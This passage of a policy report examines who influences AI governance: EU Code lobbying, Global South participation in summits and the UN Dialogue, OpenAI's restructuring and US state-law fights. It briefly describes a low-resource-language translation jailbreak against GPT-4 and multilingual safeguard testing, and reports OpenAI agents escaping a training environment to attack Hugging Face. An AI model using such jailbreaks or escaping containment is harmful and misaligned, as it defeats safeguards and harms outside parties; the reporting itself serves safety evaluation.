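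Supporters of the guidance later published case studies of how they had applied it. These show that companies used the guidance, but the companies chose and described the cases themselves. Several also had other reasons to label AI-generated content, including new laws and fear of scandals before elections. There is no clear public example of a major developer cancelling or delaying a profitable product because the Partnership asked it to. Like the internet standards bodies, the Partnership seems to have been most useful where companies already wanted a common approach.

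### The cost of keeping up

Companies and civil society groups differ most in how many people they can afford to assign. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from the EU's lobbying register that the technology industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million two years earlier, and employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists. These figures cover all digital policy, not just AI, and companies report their own spending.

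There is no comparable total for civil society, but the EU's grants for work on standards give some idea of the difference. The European Commission says it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental organisation and €366,000 to the trade unions. These grants total about €2.6 million, less than a fiftieth of the industry's lobbying budget, and have to cover standards for everything from toys to machinery as well as AI.

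Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the entire drafting of the Code. An anonymous participant from a non-profit estimated that the largest technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined, which is plausible given the register.

If a charity spends €80,000 a year to employ a policy officer, including office costs, having that officer follow the Code full time for ten months would cost about €67,000. Four specialists, one for each working group, would cost around €267,000 for the same period, which is more than many charities spend on technology policy in a year. Either sum would be negligible for a large AI developer.

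The Code was also one of several processes. Over roughly the same two years, a group interested in AI and discrimination might have wanted to follow JTC 21, the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems, negotiations to amend the AI Act, appointments to the Advisory Forum and a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. A company can assign a different team to each, but a charity has to choose among them, and its absence from one may look like a lack of interest.

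Civil society groups can save money by dividing the work. The March 2025 letter combined the expertise of rights groups, children's advocates, writers and AI safety specialists in a few pages. But groups need to know who else is taking part to share work, and the AI Office made that harder by not circulating a full list of participants.

### Who pays civil society

Few members of the public donate to groups that work on AI standards, so these groups depend on a small number of funders. Each type of funder creates a different risk.

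Company money is the most obvious concern. The Center for Democracy & Technology has long accepted donations from large technology companies as well as foundations, and companies supplied much of the early funding for the Partnership on AI. The Center's European office still opposed a change that Google and Microsoft had lobbied for, so corporate donations don't automatically stop a group from opposing large technology companies. Donations may have subtler effects. For example, a group might avoid a campaign because it expects a donor to object, which would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

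Large donors concerned about catastrophic risks have become another major source of funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of the research and policy work in AI safety. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The institute now runs the website where many people read the AI Act and the Code, and its staff advised Torchio and Goodger on their study.

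This money has made civil society far more technically competent. It may also tilt the agenda towards the dangers that a few wealthy people worry about most. Three of the four risks that developers must always assess under the Code (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) are priorities for these donors, while the Code gives discrimination less weight. But the companies' own safety frameworks have a similar emphasis, so the donors may have had little influence on the Code's priorities. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the safety of advanced AI, also signed the letter defending fundamental rights, so the groups were not simply divided between safety and rights.

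Public money has its own drawback. The organisations with EU grants for standards work get them from the Commission, which they may need to criticise for approving a standard. An endowment gives more freedom. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, gets much of its money from the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust with its own investments. Few groups have such support, and an AI institution can't give endowments to its civil society members. But it could ask every member, including academics, to disclose their main funders, and avoid filling all its public-interest seats with groups that share a main funder.

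### Remedies that have been tried

Paying organisations to take part has partly worked. A Commission evaluation in 2025 found that EU funding covered most of what standards work cost the four recognised organisations, and that they had become more active as their grants grew. They still complained about slow procedures, a shortage of specialist skills and the way standards bodies are governed. The environmental organisation receives more than twice as much as the unions but does less on AI, presumably because it has other priorities. Some funding would probably need to be reserved for AI work. Funding also can't give a group a vote or an invitation to a private meeting.

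Publishing lists of meetings is cheaper. Since 2014, commissioners and their most senior officials have had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, and the Commission extended the rule to other managers in 2025. Journalists and campaigners can use the lists to count who gets meetings. But an entry usually gives only a date, a name and a vague subject, so it wouldn't show that a company had seen an unpublished draft or persuaded an official to remove a sentence. The minutes of the Code's developer workshops would have been much more useful, but the AI Office failed to share them with the other participants.

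For its next code, on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission brought developers, industry representatives, academics and civil society together in a round of working groups and workshops, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act*. In a shared meeting, a charity can at least hear a company's claims and reply to them. Companies can still meet officials privately at other times, and nobody seems to have compared the two codes to see whether meeting together made a difference.

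Independent chairs also helped. The Code's chairs had no financial stake in AI companies and were free to criticise the Commission publicly once they finished. They also called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which would reduce its dependence on companies for technical information. But they still faced pressure to produce something companies would sign. The March letter said they appeared to be under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code for that reason.

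Walking out has a poor record. Reporters Without Borders left the Code process in protest, and drafting continued without it. One group that stayed admitted its presence let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but feared the text would get even weaker if it left. Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI likewise did more to inform the public than to change the Partnership.

The best answer to a developer's threat not to sign the Code is a law that applies anyway. Developers that reject the Code must still obey the AI Act and show that their own methods are good enough. Shortly before the Code was final, Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to use its bargaining power, because it could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures, possibly in a stricter version. Most large developers eventually signed. Meta, which did not, must still satisfy the AI Office, but without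 the legal certainty that the signatories received.

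## Does including the Global South change decisions?

Governments and campaigners from the Global South attend many more AI meetings than they did in 2023, and they have helped to move computing power, skills and finance up the agenda. There is much less evidence that they have changed a safety decision. The best evidence is a set of tests that the international network of AI safety institutes ran in ten languages, but Singapore and Japan, both rich countries, led that work.

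Attending a meeting, influencing its agenda and influencing its result are different things. If Kenya sends ten officials to a meeting on AI safety, it has attended. If the meeting spends an hour on how chatbots behave in Swahili because the officials asked, they have influenced the agenda. They influence the result only if the discussion leads someone to test or fix how a chatbot behaves in Swahili.

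Governments and civil society from the same country may also want opposite things. A Kenyan minister might want light rules to attract AI companies, while Kenyans who label data for those companies want stricter ones. Giving the minister a seat could leave the workers worse off.

The usual case for inclusion is that people in the Global South are among those most exposed to harm from AI but have had the least influence over the rules. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* makes this argument and notes that bodies such as the G7 and the OECD include only small groups of countries. This is an argument about fairness, so it could be right even if wider participation changed very few decisions.

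### Confidence in ICANN

In their survey of ICANN insiders, Jongen and Scholte found that Europeans and North Americans trusted ICANN slightly less than people from other regions did, even though they form a large majority at its meetings.

| Region of insiders | Average confidence in ICANN (0–4) |
|---|---|
| East, South-East and South Asia | 2.83 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.72 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2.69 |
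| Oceania | 2.60 |
| North America | 2.51 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2.46 |
| Europe | 2.42 |
| Russia and Central Asia | 2.05 |

Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest exceptions are the gap between Asia and Europe and the low score for Russia and Central Asia, which is based on very few people. The Asian group also includes rich countries such as Japan.

The results were different among leaders outside ICANN. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average confidence was 1.27 in the Philippines and 1.29 in South Africa, compared with 1.93 in the United States. Brazil scored 1.86, so confidence varied within the Global South. Brazil has a well-established multistakeholder internet committee, which may have made ICANN's methods more familiar there.

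In *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, Jongen and Scholte (2022) examined whether insiders who saw ICANN as unequal trusted it less. They asked about inequalities of age, gender, race, language and geography. On a scale from 0 (no inequality) to 3, insiders rated the gap in influence between the Global North and South at 2.18, and the gap between strong and weak English speakers at 2.21. Only about 5 per cent saw no North–South gap. Insiders from the Global South saw a larger North–South gap than those from the North and were more troubled by it.

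These perceptions were unrelated to confidence in ICANN, except for those about geography. For each extra point of perceived North–South inequality, the odds of higher confidence were 37 per cent lower. Someone with an otherwise even chance of reporting higher confidence would have about a 39 per cent chance.

This can be reconciled with the regional scores, in which insiders from the Global South saw more inequality but were no less confident. They estimated the North–South gap to be only 0.17 points higher than northern insiders did. By the same formula, that difference would lower the odds by about 8 per cent, which some other reason for liking ICANN could easily outweigh.

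Money may be one such reason. Since 2012, ICANN has spent heavily to support participants from regions that send few people, and it provides extensive translation. Jongen and Scholte thought this might explain the relatively high confidence of southern insiders, especially since the sceptical leaders in the Philippines and South Africa had received no such attention.

The survey also covered only people who had attended at least three of nine main meetings between October 2015 and June 2018, so it missed anyone who couldn't get a visa or soon gave up. Of the 467 insiders, 120 were white men over 40 from the Global North with advanced English, while five were women of colour aged 40 or under from the Global South without advanced English. One insider said that people without English skills "don't show up".

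Co-optation is a less flattering possibility. Jongen and Scholte suggest that participants from disadvantaged groups may appreciate ICANN's efforts to include them and gradually adopt its priorities, such as technical stability. Before the researchers mentioned inequality, they asked insiders to explain their confidence, and fewer than 5 per cent brought up any of the five kinds of inequality.

A single survey can't separate these explanations. Comparing people who narrowly won an ICANN travel grant with people who narrowly missed one would help, but it would still measure their confidence rather than their influence.

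The dispute over the .amazon domain is better evidence of influence. The retailer Amazon applied for the name in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected because it is also the name of a region, ICANN's committee of governments advised against the application, and ICANN rejected it in 2014. Amazon then won an independent review, and ICANN approved the name in 2019 despite continued objections from South America. The governments delayed Amazon for years but couldn't stop it, and they acted through a committee that campaign groups from the region couldn't join.

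### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Many more countries took part in the AI summits from 2025, but a small group had already made the most important early decisions on safety. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its declaration had the support of the EU and 28 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The British government also invited a few dozen universities, research institutes and civil society groups. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

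On the second day, the British prime minister met a smaller group of governments and companies, which backed government testing of new models before release. The EU and ten countries, none of them from the Global South, supported the plan: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same group signed the leaders' declaration and agreed to create the network of institutes. Ministers from a wider set of countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria, signed a separate statement the next day. Kenya joined the network in time for its launch that November, after the others had settled its basic purpose.

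India co-chaired the February 2025 Paris summit, which drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Civil society was more visible there, and the final statement emphasised inclusion and sustainability. About 60 countries endorsed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text didn't deal well enough with national security.

The February 2026 AI summit in Delhi was the first held in the Global South. Hundreds of thousands of people visited its exhibition and public sessions, far more than attended any of the three earlier summits. On 19 February, heads of government met in a plenary and company leaders held a separate round table. Civil society groups mostly took part through panels and side events and couldn't edit the declaration, which governments negotiated.

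The Delhi declaration included much of what developing countries had asked for. It promoted wider access to computing power and data, training for workers, AI for public services and more energy-efficient systems. It also proposed a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. On safety, it relied largely on voluntary measures led by industry. It set no limits on dangerous models and did not require companies to report accidents.

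India's role as host probably helped make access and development central to the agenda. But France had already shifted the Paris summit's focus away from catastrophic risk, and the Trump administration opposed new international rules, so the Delhi text might have been just as hesitant about safety under another host.

Some civil society groups used the Delhi summit mainly to prepare for the UN's process. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, rights groups, academics and investors, runs a project on participation in AI governance with a research centre in Delhi. According to the Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), members of the project made submissions to the UN during and after the summit, which gave them another chance to influence the UN's agenda, though not the summit's.

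### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it. Every government can take part in the Dialogue on formally equal terms.

The UN selected the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The members come from every region, and the rules call for geographical balance and allow no more than two members of the same nationality. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Members sit as individuals, so neither Global South governments nor civil society groups have seats of their own, though people who have worked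 for either can be members.

The Panel published its preliminary report a week before the Dialogue. The Group of 77 (2026), which negotiates for more than 130 developing countries, welcomed the report as scientific confirmation of its long-standing concerns, including the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few places. Civil society groups were pleased too, and Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* points out that they had long raised concerns about the power of a few technology companies and the South's lack of capacity. The Panel may have given these complaints more authority, but it can't require anyone to act on them. It isn't clear that a panel with fewer southern members would have missed problems so easy to document.

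El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the number of participants as more than 3,000, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives it as more than 4,200. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

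Even a well-attended meeting in Geneva leaves out people who can't get there. In April, the Group of 77 asked for travel support for representatives of developing countries. After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions asked the UN to help participants obtain visas, particularly those from the Global South. They also asked for at least two weeks' notice of panel changes and for ways to include people who couldn't attend or didn't get to speak. Their recommendations appear in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which also reports that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that civil society had few chances to engage directly with governments.

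These problems reinforce one another. A small group may have to pay for flights before it knows whether its speaker has a visa or a place on a panel. If the speaker arrives but isn't fluent in the language of an informal drafting session, the group has paid to send someone who can contribute little to the draft. Online meetings remove travel costs, but a fast discussion in a second or third language is still hard to follow.

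Civil society got some time in the main programme. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, gave a keynote in the high-level segment for governments (APC, 2026). The co-chairs, both diplomats, decided what to put in the summary.

### What southern governments and groups asked for

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that governments were the only type of participant to put capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

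The Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and wanted governments to remain at the centre of the UN's work. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the group's statement. Uruguay delivered that statement for the group but referred to human rights law in its own. A bloc that includes China and more than 130 other countries has to use wording that all its members accept, so its statement can hide differences between them. Japan's statement didn't mention rights either, so the omission isn't unique to the South.

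Southern civil society groups were much more critical of companies. On 3 July, two coalitions of these groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued five joint demands, listed in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). CIPESA (2026), a digital policy organisation in East and Southern Africa, published the full text, which calls for a moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights and for a shared public computing facility, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory.

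The co-chairs' 18-page summary, released on 8 September, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. The table compares these areas with the written demands, including those in *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) by the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries.

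| Demand | Who made it | Areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term help with skills, institutions and infrastructure | Group of 77, South Centre | Included, in similar terms |
| New finance, such as a Global Fund on AI | Group of 77 (voluntary finance), South Centre (the fund) | "Sustained investment", but no fund |
| Technology transfer | Group of 77, South Centre | Knowledge-sharing and access to technology |
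| National or community control over data | South Centre, southern coalitions | Unequal access to data, but not control over it |
| A shared public computing facility | Southern coalitions | Unequal computing power, but no facility |
| Greater duties for the countries that gained most from AI | Southern coalitions | Cooperation in general |
| A moratorium on high-risk systems and a binding treaty on corporations | Southern coalitions | Respect for human rights, but neither measure |
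| Precaution and protection of the environment | Southern coalitions | Weighing opportunities against risks; no mention of the environment |
| A central role for the UN | Group of 77 | Included, alongside multistakeholder engagement |

The areas of convergence are only part of the 18-page summary. A demand could appear elsewhere in it as the view of some participants, but the co-chairs would not be presenting it as a point of convergence.

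Southern governments did better than southern civil society. The co-chairs' wording on capacity is close to the Group of 77's, but the demands that would have cost companies money or restricted their products are missing. Demands for specific institutions became general support for investment and cooperation, which any government could easily accept.

Even the governments' success may not have come from attending the Dialogue. The UN's plans for AI already included capacity-building, so the Group of 77 was partly asking for something governments had already agreed to. Its members had helped write those plans, which suggests that their influence came earlier, through ordinary diplomacy.

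The five coalitions provide a stricter test, because they told the co-chairs on 31 July what the summary should contain. They asked for clear prohibitions on the most dangerous uses, a precautionary approach and cooperation on legal liability. None of these is among the areas of convergence. Human rights are among them, but the EU, Australia and Uruguay had also called for AI governance based on human rights law, so their inclusion can't be attributed to the coalitions alone.

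Child protection became one of the summary's most prominent themes, although neither the Group of 77's July statement nor the five demands of the southern coalitions included it. Rich countries had been working on it elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments on child safety at a meeting hosted by France, where advanced economies wanted a common framework and Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya took part as partners. Children in the Global South may well benefit, but this is another case in which their governments joined a discussion that others had started.

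### Testing models in more languages

The clearest link between wider participation and safety is the choice of languages for tests. A model may refuse to help with a crime when asked in English but agree when asked in another language. In 2023, researchers at Brown University in the United States translated dangerous requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying each request in several of these languages, they got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English.

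Singapore and Japan later led the network of institutes in a joint exercise on this problem. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The safeguards varied between languages and were often somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also found that automated graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so an institute that relied on software alone could have misjudged some answers.

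This test could find faults that an English-only one would miss. It also improved the method by showing that translators need to adapt prompts to local culture and that people who know the language should check the grading.

Kenya's membership in the network probably made it easier to include Swahili and check the results. But the list also included Farsi and Telugu, which are not official languages of any member government, so the institutes could evidently choose languages from countries without a seat. Brown's researchers also had no seat when they publicised the weakness.

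Civil society's contribution is easier to see in a separate project from late 2024, when Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, invited people from nine Asian countries to test four AI models for cultural bias. The participants, who included experts in language and culture, wrote prompts in English and regional languages. They could recognise an insult or stereotype that a literal translation would miss. They did not sit on a governing body, so the project is stronger evidence for paying local experts than for giving them seats.

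At the Delhi summit, several leading AI companies promised to strengthen their evaluations across languages and cultures. India had made language a priority, so this is probably the best example of a Global South host influencing companies' safety work. But the promise is voluntary and doesn't require a company to delay a model that performs badly in Hindi.

Nobody has published evidence that these tests reduced harm to users. An institute could make such evidence much easier to find by publishing results for each language and repeating the same tests on later models.

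A seat could still help an institute choose which languages to test. No institute can test every model in thousands of languages, and the most widely spoken aren't necessarily those in which people face the greatest danger. A group that runs a crisis line in Nigeria might know that young people there mix English with Hausa or Pidgin, which a test in standard English would miss. If the group could choose one test a year, its knowledge would directly affect what the institute tests.

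### Does universality weaken agreements?

An agreement that every country must accept may contain very little. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of the Global Dialogue, because including everyone gives it legitimacy but makes it harder to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The same logic applies to any committee with members who can veto decisions.

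The summits support the objection less than they seem to. The Bletchley declaration, with 29 signatories, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. The Delhi declaration had about three times as many signatories, including the United States and China, and much weaker language on safety. But China, India and Kenya had all accepted the Bletchley wording, so their presence doesn't explain the change. American policy had also changed between the summits, and rich countries meeting alone would have had to deal with that too.

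Small groups of governments don't reliably produce strong agreements. The ten countries and the EU that met in Seoul made no binding promises, and the safety commitments companies made there were voluntary. Excluding the Global South removed some possible objections, but it didn't make the remaining governments willing to restrict their own companies.

Defenders of the UN process also argue that rules need support from the countries that will have to apply them. The Group of 77 says that AI governance can't succeed if only the most technologically advanced countries shape it. In another statement, it argued that discussions of accountability and oversight are meaningful only alongside help to close the technological divide. This is partly a bargaining position, but it also has a practical basis, because a country without trained inspectors may be unable to enforce a safety rule it has signed.

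Some decisions don't need everyone's consent. For example, a few institutes could start testing in Swahili now, and a universal forum could still help them by identifying languages they had overlooked. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue in roughly this way, as a place to compare and connect the work of smaller groups. It also argues that wider access to AI is the subject most likely to produce real commitments there, because so many countries want it. Prohibitions and limits on dangerous models would probably have to begin in a smaller group that includes the countries where the leading developers are based.

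The 2026 summary wasn't a hard test of the objection, because the co-chairs issued it themselves and no single government could veto a sentence. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to move towards common understandings between governments. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will find it harder to stop governments from cutting specific promises from a text they negotiate line by line. Southern civil society may then gain more by persuading a few sympathetic delegations beforehand than by winning another speaking slot.

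## When have outside groups changed decisions about AI?

Outside groups have helped change several important decisions about AI without holding a seat on the body that made them. They usually did this by persuading someone with legal power, such as an attorney general, a senator or a member of the European Parliament. In most of these cases other powerful people wanted the same result, so it is hard to tell how much the groups contributed.

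### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. From 2019 the non-profit controlled a for-profit business that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run OpenAI, while the non-profit would fund charitable work in fields such as health and education.

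Two campaigns with different aims opposed the plan. In January 2025 a coalition of Californian foundations and non-profits asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, 2025). In April more than 50 organisations petitioned him to halt the conversion until he had valued those assets and made OpenAI transfer their value to independent non-profits (San Francisco Foundation, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). Fred Blackwell, one of the coalition's leaders, said the coalition didn't oppose such conversions in principle (KQED, *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*). In the other campaign, Not For Private Gain (2025), legal and AI experts, non-profits and former OpenAI employees called for the non-profit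 to keep control of AGI.

Both campaigns needed an attorney general to act, because members of the public generally can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, represents the beneficiaries of non-profits registered there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to hearing from "civic leaders" and to discussions with the two attorneys general. In October both agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original plan and with OpenAI's previous structure.

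| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mission comes before profit** | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| **Non-profit's control** | Managed the business | None | Appoints the corporation's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| **Right to govern AGI** | Reserved for the non-profit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| **Non-profit's financial stake** | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19 per cent | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

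The campaigners got much more than the December plan offered, but the public still lost the control it had under the old structure, except over safety and the choice of directors. A company that opens with an extreme proposal can make a large concession and still end up with more freedom than it had before.

The most important commitment in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders, when they deal with safety. OpenAI's senior managers must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

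Much depends on details that outsiders can't check. The agreement defines the committee's authority partly by referring to a September 2024 document, which Not For Private Gain says OpenAI hasn't published. Nearly all of the non-profit's directors also sit on the corporation's board. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

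The Delaware and California inquiries both began before the coalition's request in January 2025. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, according to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had begun a year and a half earlier. These dates don't fit well with the coalition's claim, in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), to have been one of the driving forces behind California's investigation. But Public Citizen had asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's charitable status a year before the coalition's request, so a different civil society group may have helped to start the Californian inquiry.

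The attorneys general also had a strong bargaining position. OpenAI needed them not to object, and needed this soon, because recent investors had made their money conditional on a change in its structure. The company disclosed that condition in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), where it also complained that the petition's arguments echoed those of competitors. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, was suing the company over the same issues.

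The final deal looks much closer to Not For Private Gain's demands than to the petition's, since no assets went to independent non-profits. This resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because Jennings had been concerned about the safety mission and the non-profit's control since the start of her review. Both officials would probably have insisted on some conditions anyway. The campaigners most likely made a weak settlement harder to defend in public and gave the officials' lawyers detailed arguments.

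So far there is little sign that the deal has made OpenAI's models safer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee already oversaw safety practices during development, but this didn't prevent the attack. In September the non-profit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director who isn't also on the corporation's board. This met the agreement's minimum, but the other nine directors still sit on both boards, according to EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

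In May 2026, the coalition asked California Attorney General Bonta to revisit the deal. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The case is pending.

### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Civil rights and consumer groups objected within days, in Demand Progress's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The clause was part of a large budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority only if everything in it concerned the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, tied the clause to federal broadband grants.

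That gave opponents a new argument. They warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Children's and youth groups, including Common Sense Media and Encode, made a different case, telling senators that families relied on state laws for protection.

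On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's loudest Republican critic. The ban would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research institute, published an analysis suggesting the exemptions might not work. The text protected those laws only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase companies could use to challenge almost any of them. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to the Senate's leaders on Monday, and by late that night Blackburn had abandoned the deal. Early on Tuesday, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

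The link between information and decision is unusually close in this case. Blackburn changed position about a day after the analysis appeared, and her stated reason matched it. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reports her saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

But Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two influential figures on the populist right, also reportedly called her office on the same Monday, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* records that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the ban. President Trump never took a specific public position on the ban, according to Axios' *What the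 AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), and that made it easier for Republican senators to vote against it.

The vote margin makes the victory look bigger than it was, since even Cruz voted to remove his own clause. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* argues that the fight was very close, and that Senate leaders chose a show of unity once they knew they had lost.

Transformer gave AI safety groups a lot of credit for building the coalition but doubted that the result showed much support for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept the ban when she thought it exempted laws protecting children and artists. The newsletter guessed that a ban limited to laws about extreme risks would have passed. Nobody can test that guess, but it is a fair warning to groups mainly concerned with risks such as the loss of human control over AI. Such a group can win as part of a coalition and then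 find that its partners don't care about its next campaign.

Supporters of the ban soon tried other routes. In November 2025 more than 250 organisations asked Congress in a letter to keep the ban out of a defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), and Congress left it out. Three weeks later Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

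In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject it (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). The bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would bar new state obligations on developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

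The text has moved steadily towards what the groups wanted, but the Democrats won control of the House that month, which could explain the latest change even if the groups' letters had no effect. The bill isn't law, so it is too early to count this as a success.

### California, Colorado and Connecticut

California's SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which campaigners backed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and could have made them liable for failing to prevent a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by industry and asked a group of academics for advice. Encode and two other advocacy groups then sponsored SB 53. In California, sponsors formally promote a bill and work on it with its author, in this case Senator Scott Wiener.

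The bill, introduced in early 2025, initially covered whistleblower protection and a public computing facility. Wiener later added duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, in line with the academics' advice. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill that September. The sponsors influenced the text, but they mostly won provisions that placed little burden on companies. Several large developers already published safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

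Audits were proposed again after a public accident, the attack on Hugging Face, did more to change OpenAI's position than a year of advocacy had. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The *OpenAI Report Card* lists independent audits and shutdown controls among the company's requests.

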